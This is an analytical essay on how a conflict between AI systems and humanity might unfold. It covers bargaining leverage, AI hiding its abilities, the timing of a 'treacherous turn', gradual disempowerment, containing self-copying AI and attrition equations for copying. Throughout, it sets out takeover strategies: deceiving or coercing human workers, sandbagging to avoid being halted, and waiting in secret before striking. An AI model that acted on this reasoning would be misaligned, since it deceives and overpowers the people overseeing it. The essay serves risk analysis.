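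With an agreement, the AI produces 1 − x of its maximum. Without one, it has all the resources but works at productivity θ and loses γ, which leaves θ − γ. It prefers to agree only if 1 − x is larger than θ − γ, which means that

x < 1 − θ + γ

People's leverage therefore has two parts: the AI's need for them (1 − θ) and the harm they can do to it (γ).

People need a share x_h of resources to live as well as they did before AI. Mohseni sets the human payoff at 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the human share and s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything and s was 1, so sx was 1. Matching that payoff after AI requires sx to equal 1 again, so x_h = 1/s.

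Suppose AI doubles the productivity of the resources that people control. Then s = 2 and people need half of all resources. If the AI is fully independent and cares nothing for people, γ must be above 1/2, because the AI would give up half of all resources only if it would lose more than that by fighting. The table shows how much harm people must be able to do at other levels of independence, assuming x_h is also enough to sustain the workforce.

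| AI's independence θ | γ needed if s = 2 (x_h = 1/2) | γ needed if s = 4 (x_h = 1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | none |
| 0.6 | above 0.1 | none |
| 0.8 | above 0.3 | above 0.05 |
| 1 | above 0.5 | above 0.25 |

Growth helps people in this model because they need a smaller share as they become more productive. But Mohseni warns that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only so far.

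γ is likely to change as the AI grows. If people can destroy only a fixed amount of equipment, then damage worth half of the AI's output today would be worth a twentieth after its output had grown tenfold. Damage that grows with the AI keeps its weight: losing the power supply to half its hardware costs it half its output at any size. Whether people could do that much damage depends on how well they could cut AI off from its hardware.

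Passing the test in the table shows only that a good deal is possible. An AI with all the bargaining power would give people just enough to keep them working, or what they could get without a deal if that was more. Either could leave them worse off than before AI. Being needed may keep workers alive but not free or comfortable, and they lose even that protection once AI stops needing them. Mohseni compares them to American horses and mules, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

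Competition among human suppliers makes their deal with the AI even worse. If the AI can get the same input from any of several groups, they undercut one another until each receives only what it would have had without a deal. Tens of millions of indispensable workers would therefore have very little leverage unless they acted together. A small group that controlled something the AI couldn't get elsewhere would have far more leverage, but might use it only for its own benefit.

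Mohseni also considers the objection that an AI with no need for people might leave them alone. That could happen if the AI wanted nothing they had. But an AI with open-ended goals would want their land, energy and materials, and could get these without violence by outbidding people.

### Keeping the suppliers alive

The main reply to the hardware view is that a competent AI wouldn't kill its suppliers too early, precisely because doing so would be suicidal. It would keep the existing power station workers on the job, by paying some, deceiving some and threatening others, until it had robots to replace them. Cotra, who makes this reply herself, thinks AI could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what it needs, perhaps in secret, and could plausibly hold power over the world while still depending on human labor.

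The AI side could bribe or terrorise a few hundred specialists at one guarded site more easily than tens of millions of workers spread from Chilean mines to Taiwanese fabs. The larger workforce would need food, housing and medicine supplied by other people, and some workers would strike or sabotage the machines. The AI side would have to protect these workers from its own war, and would have trouble starving or bombing its opponents without damaging its own reserve. That gives people a good deal of protection while the number of workers needed stays high, which is why Cotra wants somebody to track that number.

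A more drastic version of the reply assumes that AI would not need the workers. If people disappeared, AI would still have every chip, solar panel and spare part on the planet. The grid might fail within days or weeks, but solar panels can work for decades, and carefully kept chips might too. One thought experiment begins with a single capable AI on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Whenever the robots find another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself, and if one robot breaks, the other repairs it. Such a population could spend a century relearning how to make chips because it would be under no time pressure.

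Better software would let the same chips run more copies. If software improved threefold each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, an AI side that lost half its chips every year and replaced none could run 1.5 times as many copies as at the start after one year and 3.4 times as many after three. Cotra's warning that such gains run out applies here too.

The thought experiment shows that killing the suppliers needn't be suicidal for an AI that has a few working robots and plenty of time, but it starts after the war is over. While people are still fighting, every robot searching a warehouse for chips and every field of solar panels is a target. The AI would have a tiny replacement rate while it was taking losses, so it could survive killing its suppliers only if it had nearly won already.

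An AI that kept its workers would have a different problem, because people could see their leverage shrinking as robots took over. Mohseni shows that people may then do best to halt the AI's development early, even when both sides would gain from continuing, since an AI that will soon be stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. That would give a capable AI a reason to look weaker than it is. In Mohseni's model, if AIs lose little by hiding their abilities and highly capable AIs are fairly rare, all the highly capable ones hide, including those that mean well, and people can no longer tell from tests when they need to act.

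## The view that the contest would be decided before losses could add up

If an AI hid its strength until people could no longer stop it, the two sides might never fight a war of attrition. A higher replacement rate takes time to produce a large advantage. In the earlier example of two armies, North could train 400 more replacements a month than South, which put it 2,400 soldiers ahead after six months. If the war had ended after one day, North would have been ahead by about 13 soldiers.

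This view has three versions, and the AI wins in two of them. In the first, a far more capable AI prepares in secret and strikes only when it is almost certain to succeed. In the second, economies and armies come to rely on AI so heavily that people lose control without a fight. In the third, people win because they notice a weak attempt and end it before it spreads.

| | Sudden strike | Peaceful handover | Early detection |
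|---|---|---|---|
| AI's lead in ability | Very large | Large enough to replace people in most jobs | Small |
| Secrecy | Essential until the strike | Unnecessary | Fails |
| AI's need for human labour | Gone by the time of the strike, unless AI spares the workers | Shrinks with people's consent | Still high |
| When copying matters | Before the contest | Before the contest | During it, while AI tries to spread |

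### Waiting until success is almost certain

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a takeover in four stages, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises. Researchers build an AI that can help improve itself. It then takes over most of that work and becomes far more capable. Next it prepares in secret, behaving well while it makes a long-term plan and, if necessary, escapes human control. It acts openly only in the last stage, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. Bostrom calls the sudden change from cooperation to attack a "treacherous turn".

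The case for waiting is easy to put in numbers. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of success today and would have a 90% chance in a year. In the meantime, there is a 10% risk that people discover its plans and shut it down. Waiting gives it an overall chance of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so it should wait. In general, waiting pays if

(1 − q) × p₂ > p₁

where p₁ is its chance now, p₂ is its chance later and q is the risk of discovery while it waits.

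The formula also shows that the argument depends heavily on secrecy. If the risk of discovery were 50%, waiting would reduce the AI's chance to 45%, so it would do better to strike at once with a 50% chance. An AI that already had a 95% chance and hoped to reach 99% should wait only if the risk was below about 4%. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* points out that an immortal digital entity could plan over much longer periods than people usually consider. But it would have to stay hidden all that time, and its developer might replace it. Bostrom suggests that an AI facing replacement might accept shutdown if it expected its successor to have similar goals.

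The sudden-strike argument also depends on a very large gap in ability. In *The Problem*, MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, describes the minimum for superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. Each would do almost two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that physical experiments would slow them down, but expects them to find ways to need fewer. It compares the result to a 21st-century army fighting an 11th-century one. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar comparison in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), with a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern military. The regiment would lose even with ten times as many horses in reserve, and a large human reserve likewise would not help against a large enough gap in ability.

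MIRI adds that a superintelligence could prepare many attempts at once and would need only one to work. If it had five independent plans, each with a 50% chance of success, all five would fail only about 3% of the time. The plans probably wouldn't be fully independent, though, since people who uncovered one would start looking for others.

Copying could help the AI a great deal while it prepared to strike, because more copies could do more research and run more of the economy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect in *If Anyone Builds It* that AI could use human computers, robots and laboratories until it was able to build its own. After a successful strike, people could no longer inflict losses, so the AI's replacement rate would hardly matter. The timing would be difficult, however, because the AI would have to stay hidden until robots could maintain its hardware, or seize control sooner and keep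 human workers alive to do that work.

Some critics doubt that intelligence brings so much power. In a review quoted in the reading-group guide, the computer scientist Ernest Davis notes that Bostrom credits humanity's physical power to a fairly small increase in brain size, and that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to people with a man's relation to a mouse, and Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

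Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, makes a more practical objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes its developer and takes over the world. Kraus sees a chance to stop Sable at nearly every step. The developer could have taken warning signs seriously, guarded the weights better and used cheap models to read the AI's outputs and memory for signs of malice. Society in the story is also nearly passive. Nobody does any real safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI even after a catastrophe. But even careful testing might not expose an AI that was biding its time.

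### Could defences spoil a quick victory?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote the most detailed challenge to the sudden strike. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the economy and then kills almost everyone within hours with a biological attack. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) contains Buterin's full essay, with replies.

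Buterin mainly objects that in the scenario the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. The scenario has people curing cancer and even ageing by 2029, and he thinks a world that could do this could also protect its buildings and computers. He argues that defences could blunt biological attacks, hacking and persuasion.

He combines several modest defences against disease. Cleaner indoor air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, which multiply to a factor of 18. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so this would reduce that number to one or fewer. He expects developers to counter hacking by using bug-finding AI on their own software before release. To resist persuasion, each person could have a loyal AI adviser only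 slightly less capable than the AI trying to manipulate them. If time was short, it might be enough for politicians, officials and key programmers to have one.

Buterin thinks a biological war with AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. But an AI that already held a powerful position would have a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it. If it attacked anyway and many people survived, the war would not end quickly, and reserves and replacement rates would matter.

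His defences work only if local authorities run physical security with systems that Consensus-1 doesn't control and can't disable all at once. They also fail if Consensus-1 controls information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski replied that these conditions wouldn't hold in *AI 2027*. The best AIs in the scenario are all allied, and they would develop the defences. If a defence threatened their plans, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Demski also expects a superintelligence to find a better method of attack than any people can think of in advance.

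Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly rival AI could foil any particular strategy, but he expects the leading companies to merge with their competitors or crush them first. He thinks even a six-month lead might be too much for a friendly AI to overcome. He also points out that a country could survive the first attack and still lose. France, for example, might protect its power grid from hackers and still have to defeat an army of robots built in the United States and China. He concedes that real events would probably be messier than his scenario.

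Tom Davidson doubts that an AI could hold back defences without being detected. Its developer could ask both the AI and human experts to list the 50 most promising defensive projects. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be suspicious, and the developer could train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo replies that outside experts could easily list reforms that would stop OpenAI from gathering too much power, and that OpenAI isn't carrying out most of them, yet there is no consensus that this proves bad intentions. Similarly, an AI could fund plenty of impressive defensive projects and neglect only those that would stop it.

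The researcher Lukas Finnveden thinks the comparison depends on how many people apply pressure. If the whole staff of an AI company distrusted its AI and insisted on good defences, they would have much more influence than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Davidson admits that a company probably wouldn't try this hard.

Demski's reply is strongest against defences that people need a superintelligence to design, and much weaker against ventilation, air filters and better-tested software. People can start on those now, without help from an AI that might betray them, but they lack the will to pay for them. Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared, which is a fair question to put to anyone who expects defences to arrive in time. Buterin says his own argument becomes more convincing the longer superhuman AI takes to arrive.

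### Losing control without a fight

AI might not need to strike. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could permanently lose control without a sudden leap in AI ability or a plot by the AIs.

The argument starts with why governments and economies serve people as well as they do. Voting and consumer choice are part of the reason, but these systems also need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Governments that live on oil revenue already have less need to listen to their citizens. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, every government could be in that position.

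Competition pushes companies and countries to hand over work and control to AI. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human soldiers may fall behind a rival with automated forces. Copying adds to this pressure, since an employer can add AI workers for the price of the computing power. On this view, AI gains jobs and military posts because of its higher replacement rate, long before anyone thinks of it as an opponent.

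Automated security forces would also make resistance harder. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and they can stand aside while a crowd overthrows the government. AI forces might do neither, and with good enough surveillance a state could stop a protest before it grew. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that this process ends at supremacy, when AI production would run better without people. By then, she writes, every country would rely completely on an automated military, and a takeover would be "trivial". Her claim assumes that the countries' AI forces would act together, or at least that none would defend people.

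In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe a scenario in which people resist far too late for losses in the fighting to decide the outcome. Robots become popular as assistants and friends, and some countries grant them legal rights. The robots then take over most jobs and become the majority of consumers and voters. Landowners earn more from solar panels than from crops, and food runs short. People protest, and some turn to violence, but the robots outnumber them and quickly kill those who fight, while most of the others starve.

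Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection that people would notice by arguing that attempts to protect people in one area can weaken them in another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies to support the unemployed, citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for taxes.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) finds this picture far too smooth because its feedback always makes things worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks people would organise, argue and fight over AI, and that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a major upheaval before any such system existed. Even mistaken expectations can have real effects, as when customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

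This is a good reason to expect resistance while people still do essential work and can refuse to do it, but it doesn't show that the resistance would succeed. A country that banned automated forces would still face rivals that had them, and people might use much of their strength fighting one another, with AI systems on several sides.

### Catching a weak attempt

Early detection would work best against an AI that isn't much more capable than people and still needs them to keep its hardware running. Such an AI might well attack too soon, as people sometimes do, because it could misjudge its chances or fear that a stronger rival would soon appear. If many AI systems were tempted to attack, the first to act would tend to be one that badly overestimated itself. People might then need to shut down only a few sites to stop it.

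Davidson adds that AIs plotting together might betray one another, since any of them could report the rest for a reward. People could use courts and contracts to make the offer more believable. Finnveden favours trying this but doubts that people would credibly offer a large share of future resources, which is what an ambitious AI might want.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect people to get a useful warning. They argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, that a superintelligence wouldn't make a clumsy attempt, so any early disaster would come from a much weaker system. People could then draw the wrong lesson and demand a smarter AI to prevent the next disaster. AIs have already cheated on tasks and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and the public was mostly indifferent. They add that governments still allowed most research that makes viruses more dangerous after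 the COVID pandemic, even though experts couldn't rule out a laboratory leak.

Kraus thinks the claim that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks" is so sweeping that it would need its own book. He also questions the sharp break that Yudkowsky and Soares assume between AI that people can safely study and AI that could defeat humanity. If ability rises gradually, developers can apply what they learn from each failed attempt to the next system, but if it jumps, the methods that stopped a weak AI may be useless against its successor.

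Better defences could also change which attempts people see. If people are good at uncovering hidden plans, waiting becomes dangerous for an AI, so it may strike too soon. If they are good only at defeating open attacks, a strategic AI has more reason to wait, and its eventual attack is more likely to succeed.

Once an AI has made its attempt, copying matters a great deal because people are trying to contain it before it spreads. If the number of computers running a rogue AI doubles every day, people have to shut down more than half of them each day to make the number fall. If it doubles only once a week, shutting down 10% a day is enough. Delay also makes containment harder, since ten computers would become 10,240 after ten days of daily doubling, if that many suitable machines were within reach. If people start too late to find every copy, they can no longer count on a quick ending, and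 both sides have to fight with whatever they can replace.

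## Replacement speed against the size of the reserve: a model with numbers

In a long fight, an AI side would replace its losses faster, because it could start a new instance in minutes. People might have the larger reserve, or might be able to shrink the AI's. Military analysts have equations that can partly settle which advantage counts for more. Applying them to AI is only an illustration, because they were designed for human armies and fit real battles poorly, and the numbers used here are hypothetical. But they help show what fast copying can and can't do for a side.

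### Lanchester's square and linear laws

The basic equations come from Lanchester (1916), a British engineer who was writing about military aircraft at the start of the First World War. In *Aircraft in Warfare*, he compared sword fights with gunfights. In a sword fight, each man faces roughly one opponent, so bringing twice as many men gains little at the front line. With guns, a whole army can fire at the same few enemies, so each man in the smaller force takes more fire than he can return.

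Let m and n be the numbers of fighters on two sides. One fighter on side m puts αₘ enemies out of action each month, and one on side n puts out αₙ. If everyone can aim at everyone, then

dm/dt = −αₙ·n

dn/dt = −αₘ·m

The term dm/dt is the rate at which m changes, so the first line means that side m loses fighters in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it. It follows that αₘ·m² − αₙ·n² stays the same throughout the battle. Under this rule, called the square law, the side with the larger product of effectiveness and squared numbers wins.

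The lecture notes *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* explain Lanchester's square law with 1,000 rifles fighting 200 machine guns, each with 25 times a rifle's firepower. Five rifles can shoot at each machine gun, so it lasts a fifth as long as a rifle and does five times as much damage before it is destroyed, instead of 25 times. The two sides are therefore equal.

Under the law, an army is stronger when it stays together. In one of Lanchester's examples, 1,000 Blue soldiers meet 1,000 equally good Red soldiers who have split into two groups of 500. Blue wipes out the first group with 866 men left and the second with 707 left, so it loses 293 men in all while Red loses all 1,000.

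The linear law covers fighting in which extra numbers can't gang up on the enemy, as with swords. It also covers artillery that fires blindly into an area, where shells hit less often as the targets thin out. Each side's losses then depend on both forces:

dm/dt = −αₙ·m·n

dn/dt = −αₘ·m·n

Here αₘ·m − αₙ·n stays the same, so doubling a force's size only doubles its strength. The α values must be much smaller in this version because the equations multiply them by the sizes of both forces. MacKay (2005) adds in *Lanchester combat models* that a force under blind fire becomes safer by spreading over a larger area.

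Neither law includes reinforcements. Both forces can only shrink, so the equations can't yet say anything about copying.

### Adding replacements

The political scientist Ian Bellany filled that gap with an idea from ecology. A habitat has a carrying capacity, the largest population it can support, and Bellany (1999), in *Modelling War*, gave each army a similar ceiling that depends on its country's economy, population and allies. New troops arrive quickly when the army is far below the ceiling and slowly when it is close. In the notation of the lecture notes *War Duration*, with m now standing for the AI force and n for the human force, the equations are

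dm/dt = ρₘ(Kₘ − m) − αₙ·n

dn/dt = ρₙ(Kₙ − n) − αₘ·m

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the first example |
|---|---|---|
| m, n | AI and human units in action now | these change over time |
| Kₘ, Kₙ | ceiling of each side | 100 and 100 |
| ρₘ, ρₙ | replacement speed, as the share of the gap below the ceiling that a side fills per month | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| αₘ | human units that one AI unit puts out of action per month | 0.05 |
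| αₙ | AI units that one human unit puts out of action per month | 0.05 |

With these values, a side with no units left can field new ones at a rate of 10 a month, while a side with 90 units can add only one a month.

The forces stop changing when each side's replacements equal its losses. That happens at

m = ρₙ(ρₘKₘ − αₙKₙ) ÷ (ρₘρₙ − αₘαₙ)

n = ρₘ(ρₙKₙ − αₘKₘ) ÷ (ρₘρₙ − αₘαₙ)

In the example, each side settles at 66.7 units, losing and replacing 3.3 a month. Bellany thought this kind of balance explained why modern wars tend to drag on.

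The balance requires three conditions:

- **ρₘKₘ > αₙKₙ.** The AI side's fastest possible rate of replacement exceeds the losses that a full-strength human force would cause. Otherwise people can wear the AI force down to nothing.
- **ρₙKₙ > αₘKₘ.** The same is true of the human side.
- **ρₘρₙ > αₘαₙ.** Small disturbances die out. If the AI force gains 4 units in the example, the human force shrinks by 2, which lets the AI force grow by 1 more. Each round is smaller than the last, so the forces settle down again.

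Multiplying the two survival conditions together gives the stability condition, so if both sides can survive, the balance is automatically stable.

### Copying without limit

To represent instant copying, let ρₘ grow without limit. The AI side then fills any gap below its ceiling as soon as it opens, and the forces settle at

m = Kₘ

n = Kₙ − αₘKₘ/ρₙ

The result no longer depends on the AI's replacement speed or on αₙ, the human side's effectiveness against instances. The AI side replaces destroyed instances at once, so destroying any number of them has no lasting effect, and the size of the AI force now depends only on its ceiling. The condition for human survival is still ρₙKₙ > αₘKₘ, which doesn't include the AI's replacement speed either.

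| Case | AI ceiling | AI replacement speed | AI effectiveness | AI force settles at | Human force settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sides | 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Near-instant copying | 100 | very high | 0.05 | 100 | 50 |
| The same with half the AI ceiling | 50 | very high | 0.05 | 50 | 75 |
| The same with the full ceiling and more effective AI | 100 | very high | 0.12 | 100 | 0 |

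In this example, near-instant copying gives the AI side an advantage that reduces the human side's force by a quarter. But if people can halve the AI side's ceiling, they end up better off than they were against a slow AI side with its full ceiling. With near-instant copying and a ceiling of 67, the AI side does only as well as the slow side did with 100.

Most of the benefit comes well before replacement is instant. If the AI side's replacement speed rises from 0.1 to 0.2, its force settles at about 86. At a speed of 1, which means filling most of a gap within a month, it settles at 97. The largest models take about five minutes to start on standard software, which corresponds to a speed of roughly 8,600 and a force of 99.9997. Kim and colleagues started instances faster still, which matters to a cloud company with customers waiting but would make no visible difference in this model.

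Replacement speed does matter when it is low. Below 0.05, the AI side would fail its own survival condition, and a large enough human force could wear it down. Copying removes that danger as long as the hardware survives, so the first view is right that people couldn't win by destroying instances, but this doesn't mean the AI side would win.

In the last row of the table, people lose because each AI unit does more damage, and faster copying only makes the defeat come sooner. At full strength the AI side puts 12 human units out of action a month, and the human side can never field more than 10 replacements. A human force that starts at 100 is gone after about 18 months. If the AI side replaced its losses no faster than people do, and both sides started at full strength, the human force would still collapse, but it would take about 28 months.

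(The formula actually gives a human force of −20 in this case. Taylor (1982), in *Theoretical analysis of the general linear model for lanchester-type combat*, warns that forces can go negative in models with replacements unless the modeller switches the equations off in time.)

People could avoid this collapse by keeping the AI ceiling below 83 or by raising their own replacement speed above 0.12. In the milder case, where they settle at 50, they could get back to 75 by halving the AI ceiling, doubling their own replacement speed, or raising their own ceiling by a quarter. Human replacement speed still matters because people don't come close to replacing their losses instantly.

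The modeller doesn't need to decide how many soldiers one instance is worth. MacKay shows that the choice of unit doesn't change the winner in Lanchester's model, provided the effectiveness figures are adjusted to match. The same is true here. If ten instances count as one unit, the AI ceiling falls to a tenth and each unit does ten times the damage, so αₘKₘ, the damage the whole AI side can do in a month at full strength, stays the same.

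Bellany estimated values for the model from British and French forces and losses on the Western Front in the First World War. One unit put about 0.32 enemy units out of action per year, and each side filled about 0.45 of the gap between its current size and its ceiling per year. With equal ceilings, each army would settle at 58% of its maximum. If one army had been able to replace its losses instantly, the other would have fallen to 29% but stayed in the field. To wipe out its opponent, the army with instant replacement would have needed a ceiling about 1.4 times as high as the opponent's. These figures are rough because Bellany had to assume that both sides were equally effective and replaced losses at the same speed.

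### When the ceiling can fall

Bellany treated the ceilings as fixed and called this a simplification, since economies can grow or shrink in wartime and an enemy can attack them. He thought such attacks often decided modern wars. In the 1990–91 Gulf War, an arms embargo and weeks of bombing had badly damaged Iraq's ability to resupply its army before the ground war began. When the front is stable, a side can shift some of its effort from the front to attacking the enemy's supplies at little risk.

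In the model, people lose nothing by making this move against an instant copier, because attacks on instances weren't achieving anything. The AI side could use the same strategy. If it halved the human ceiling to 50, it would reduce the human force to zero, even at the lower effectiveness of 0.05. But it might destroy the people and industries that maintain its hardware.

To let the AI ceiling change, suppose the AI side loses a share δ of its hardware every month and receives r new units. Then

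dKₘ/dt = r − δKₘ

and the ceiling settles at r/δ, where losses and deliveries are equal. (The earlier example of a shrinking chip stock used the same sum.)

Suppose the AI side starts with a ceiling of 100, loses 5% of its hardware a month and receives 2 units a month. Its ceiling falls to 73 after one year and 58 after two, and eventually approaches 2/0.05, or 40. With instant copying and an effectiveness of 0.05, the AI force falls with its ceiling to 40 and the human force settles at 80.

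The contest is closer with the more effective AI, at 0.12. If the human force starts at 100, it shrinks to about 25 in month 20. By then the AI ceiling has fallen far enough for the human force to start growing again, and it eventually reaches 52. If instead the AI side loses only 1% of its hardware a month and receives 0.4 units, its ceiling falls toward the same 40, but much more slowly. The human force is gone after a little over two years, while the AI ceiling is still about 86. People therefore have to reduce the ceiling fast enough as well as far enough. The AI side's replacement speed matters again here, but now it is the speed of replacing hardware.

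Better software would let the same hardware run more copies. At the threefold yearly improvement that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, people would have to destroy about 9% of the AI's hardware every month to stop the number of copies from rising, even if no new hardware arrived. The extra copies would help the AI side only if it was short of copies rather than, for example, drones.

### How well the equations fit real battles

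Lanchester expected people to object that no equation can account for morale, leadership or luck. He answered that anyone who compares the sizes of two armies is already using mathematics, in a cruder form. That is a fair reason to try modelling combat with equations, but the results have been poor.

In the Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), the historian Christopher Lawrence lists nine tests on historical data, including several on the battle of Kursk and the Ardennes campaign in the Second World War. None could establish the square law, and the linear law did hardly any better. Lawrence says that no test on real data has ever shown that Lanchester's equations apply to ground combat. That may be slightly too strong, since MacKay cites J. H. Engel's 1954 paper on Iwo Jima, *A verification of Lanchester's law*.

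Two of the nine tests show how the laws fail. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) reanalysed an earlier study using data from the entire campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither law fitted. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) used detailed daily records and found that many versions fitted about equally well, but that none of the basic versions, and none with constant effectiveness, fitted particularly well. A more recent test, *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), found that the square law was off by 7% for German forces in the opening phase at Kursk, but equations fitted to Kursk are fitted with the course of the battle already known.

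MacKay isn't surprised by the poor fit. The square law assumes that everybody is fighting at once, and armies rarely keep good records when that happens. Good data are more likely to come from a series of separate small engagements, where the assumption fails.

The square law still appears in arguments about AI and war. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommends, among other things, that the US military use AI in ways that exploit mass. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable* illustrates the case for numbers with Germany's Me 262 jet, which was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs would cancel that advantage, because three squared is nine. But Horwood, MacKay and Price examined data from various air campaigns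 and found that air combat doesn't follow the square law, and that attackers and defenders follow different rules.

Bellany's version has weaker support. It relies mainly on John Voevodsky's data from five wars, in which the forces in the field grew quickly at first and then levelled off, as the equations predict. *War Duration* points out that Bellany derives this curve only by assuming that the two sides have equal effectiveness and equal replacement speeds, which it calls "two big ifs". Even then, the derivation gives the curve for the two armies combined, whereas Voevodsky found it in each army separately.

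### Which results survive

The main result about copying doesn't depend on the square law, because a side that replaces every loss at once stays at its ceiling under any rule for losses. The collapse of the human force is less certain. Suppose the AI side fires blindly, so human losses follow the linear law, and it does the same damage as before when both forces are at 100. With the more effective AI, the human force then settles at about 45 instead of disappearing, because the remaining units become harder to hit. An AI side would therefore be much more dangerous if it could find its targets.

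Constant effectiveness is another weak assumption. An AI side might learn during the war, and in the example, doubling its effectiveness from 0.05 to 0.1 would be enough to destroy the human force. But crowding might reduce what each extra unit adds. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* reports that the analyst Joshua Epstein criticized the original laws for ignoring this effect and for assuming that armies never retreat to limit their losses.

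The equations also leave out surrender. In *Discrete Lanchester attrition models*, Hankin (2024) studies a version in which a fleet gives up as soon as it falls two or three ships behind. Under a similar rule here, if people gave up once their force fell below 60, the instant copier would win after about 16 months, even though the human force could have held out at 50 indefinitely. If people had halved the AI ceiling at the start, their force would have stayed above 75 and they would have kept fighting.

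The equations also make little allowance for surprise. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) contrasts their fixed outcomes with the unpredictability of real war. In the example with near-instant copying, a sudden attack that cut the human force from 50 to 10 would have no lasting effect, because the force would grow back towards 50. Bellany notes that a side can't recover from a sudden loss larger than its steady-state force. A capable attacker would also target the factories and governments that make recovery possible, so the model can't rule out a quick AI victory.

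The fixed ceiling is more realistic for software than for people, because a destroyed instance leaves its chip free for another copy, while a dead soldier can't be recruited again. In the example with near-instant copying, the human side loses 5 units a month, so after 20 months it has lost as many units as its entire ceiling, but the equations still add replacements as if none of those losses were permanent. *Contributions to Lanchester combat theory* (1968) instead uses finite reserves, which each side draws on until only one can still replace its losses. If half of the human losses were permanent and no new recruits came of age, the human ceiling would fall by 2.5 units a month, and the force that looked steady at 50 would be gone in about two and a half years.

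## What is lost when a pilot, a soldier or an AI instance is destroyed

In Bellany's equations, every replacement is equal to the fighter it replaces. Armies rarely manage that, because a recruit lacks the experience of the soldier who died. A pilot and an aircraft are separate losses, and in the Second World War Germany and Japan could replace aircraft much faster than good pilots.

### Aircraft without pilots

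At the end of 1943 the Luftwaffe, Germany's air force, had 2,395 pilots of single-engine fighters in its frontline units. Over the next five months it lost 2,262, nearly as many as it had started with, according to the historian Williamson Murray in *Defeat*, a chapter of his history of the Luftwaffe. In mid-May 1944 Adolf Galland, who was responsible for the fighter arm, reported losing 489 pilots and receiving only 396 new ones from the training centres. Flying schools had also given up more than 80 instructors to fly in combat units, which left fewer people to train new pilots.

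The new pilots were also much less prepared than their opponents, with 60 to 80 hours in operational aircraft compared with an average of 225 for British and American pilots. In the book's *Conclusion*, Murray writes that heavy losses forced the schools to shorten training, so new pilots died sooner and the schools had to shorten it further. By the first half of 1943 the fighter force was losing as many aircraft to accidents and other non-combat causes as to the enemy. The few pilots who survived the early years became extremely good. Of the 107 German aces with more than 100 victories, only 8 joined their squadrons after mid-1942, though the later arrivals also had less time to reach 100.

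German factories built more fighters in the summer of 1944 than at any other time in the war, but hundreds of these had neither pilots nor fuel. Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, had said in early 1943 that he would rather have a mass of aircraft grounded for lack of petrol than no aircraft at all. Fuel was short because American bombers had begun a sustained attack on Germany's synthetic-fuel plants on 12 May 1944. By the end of July, the bombing had knocked out 98% of the country's capacity to make aviation fuel.

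Japan went through something similar. The figures below come from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946).

| Japanese air forces | Early in the war | Late in the war |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft built per month | 642 | 2,572 |
| Aircraft lost per month | about 500 | over 2,000 |
| Aircraft available for combat | 2,625 | 5,000, plus 5,400 for suicide attacks |
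| Flying personnel | about 12,000 | over 35,000 |
| Average pilot's flying hours | 500 (army), 650 (navy) | just over 100 |

Japan never ran short of pilots by headcount. Its navy had 3,615 in January 1942 and 9,671 two years later, according to *IJN pilots and planes*, Eugen Pinak's translation of tables from Japan's official war history. But it had lost its fully trained air units in the Solomon Islands and New Guinea, and a growing fuel shortage limited how much the new pilots could fly. American pilots had about 600 flying hours at the end of the war.

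### If pilots had been copyable

If Germany could have put a copy of its best pilot into every cockpit, it would have lost no skill when it lost 2,262 pilots. It could also have closed its flying schools and saved their fuel. In Bellany's terms, copying would have raised the effectiveness of each unit as well as the speed of replacement. Copying is therefore more valuable than it looked in the model, where only the speed changed.

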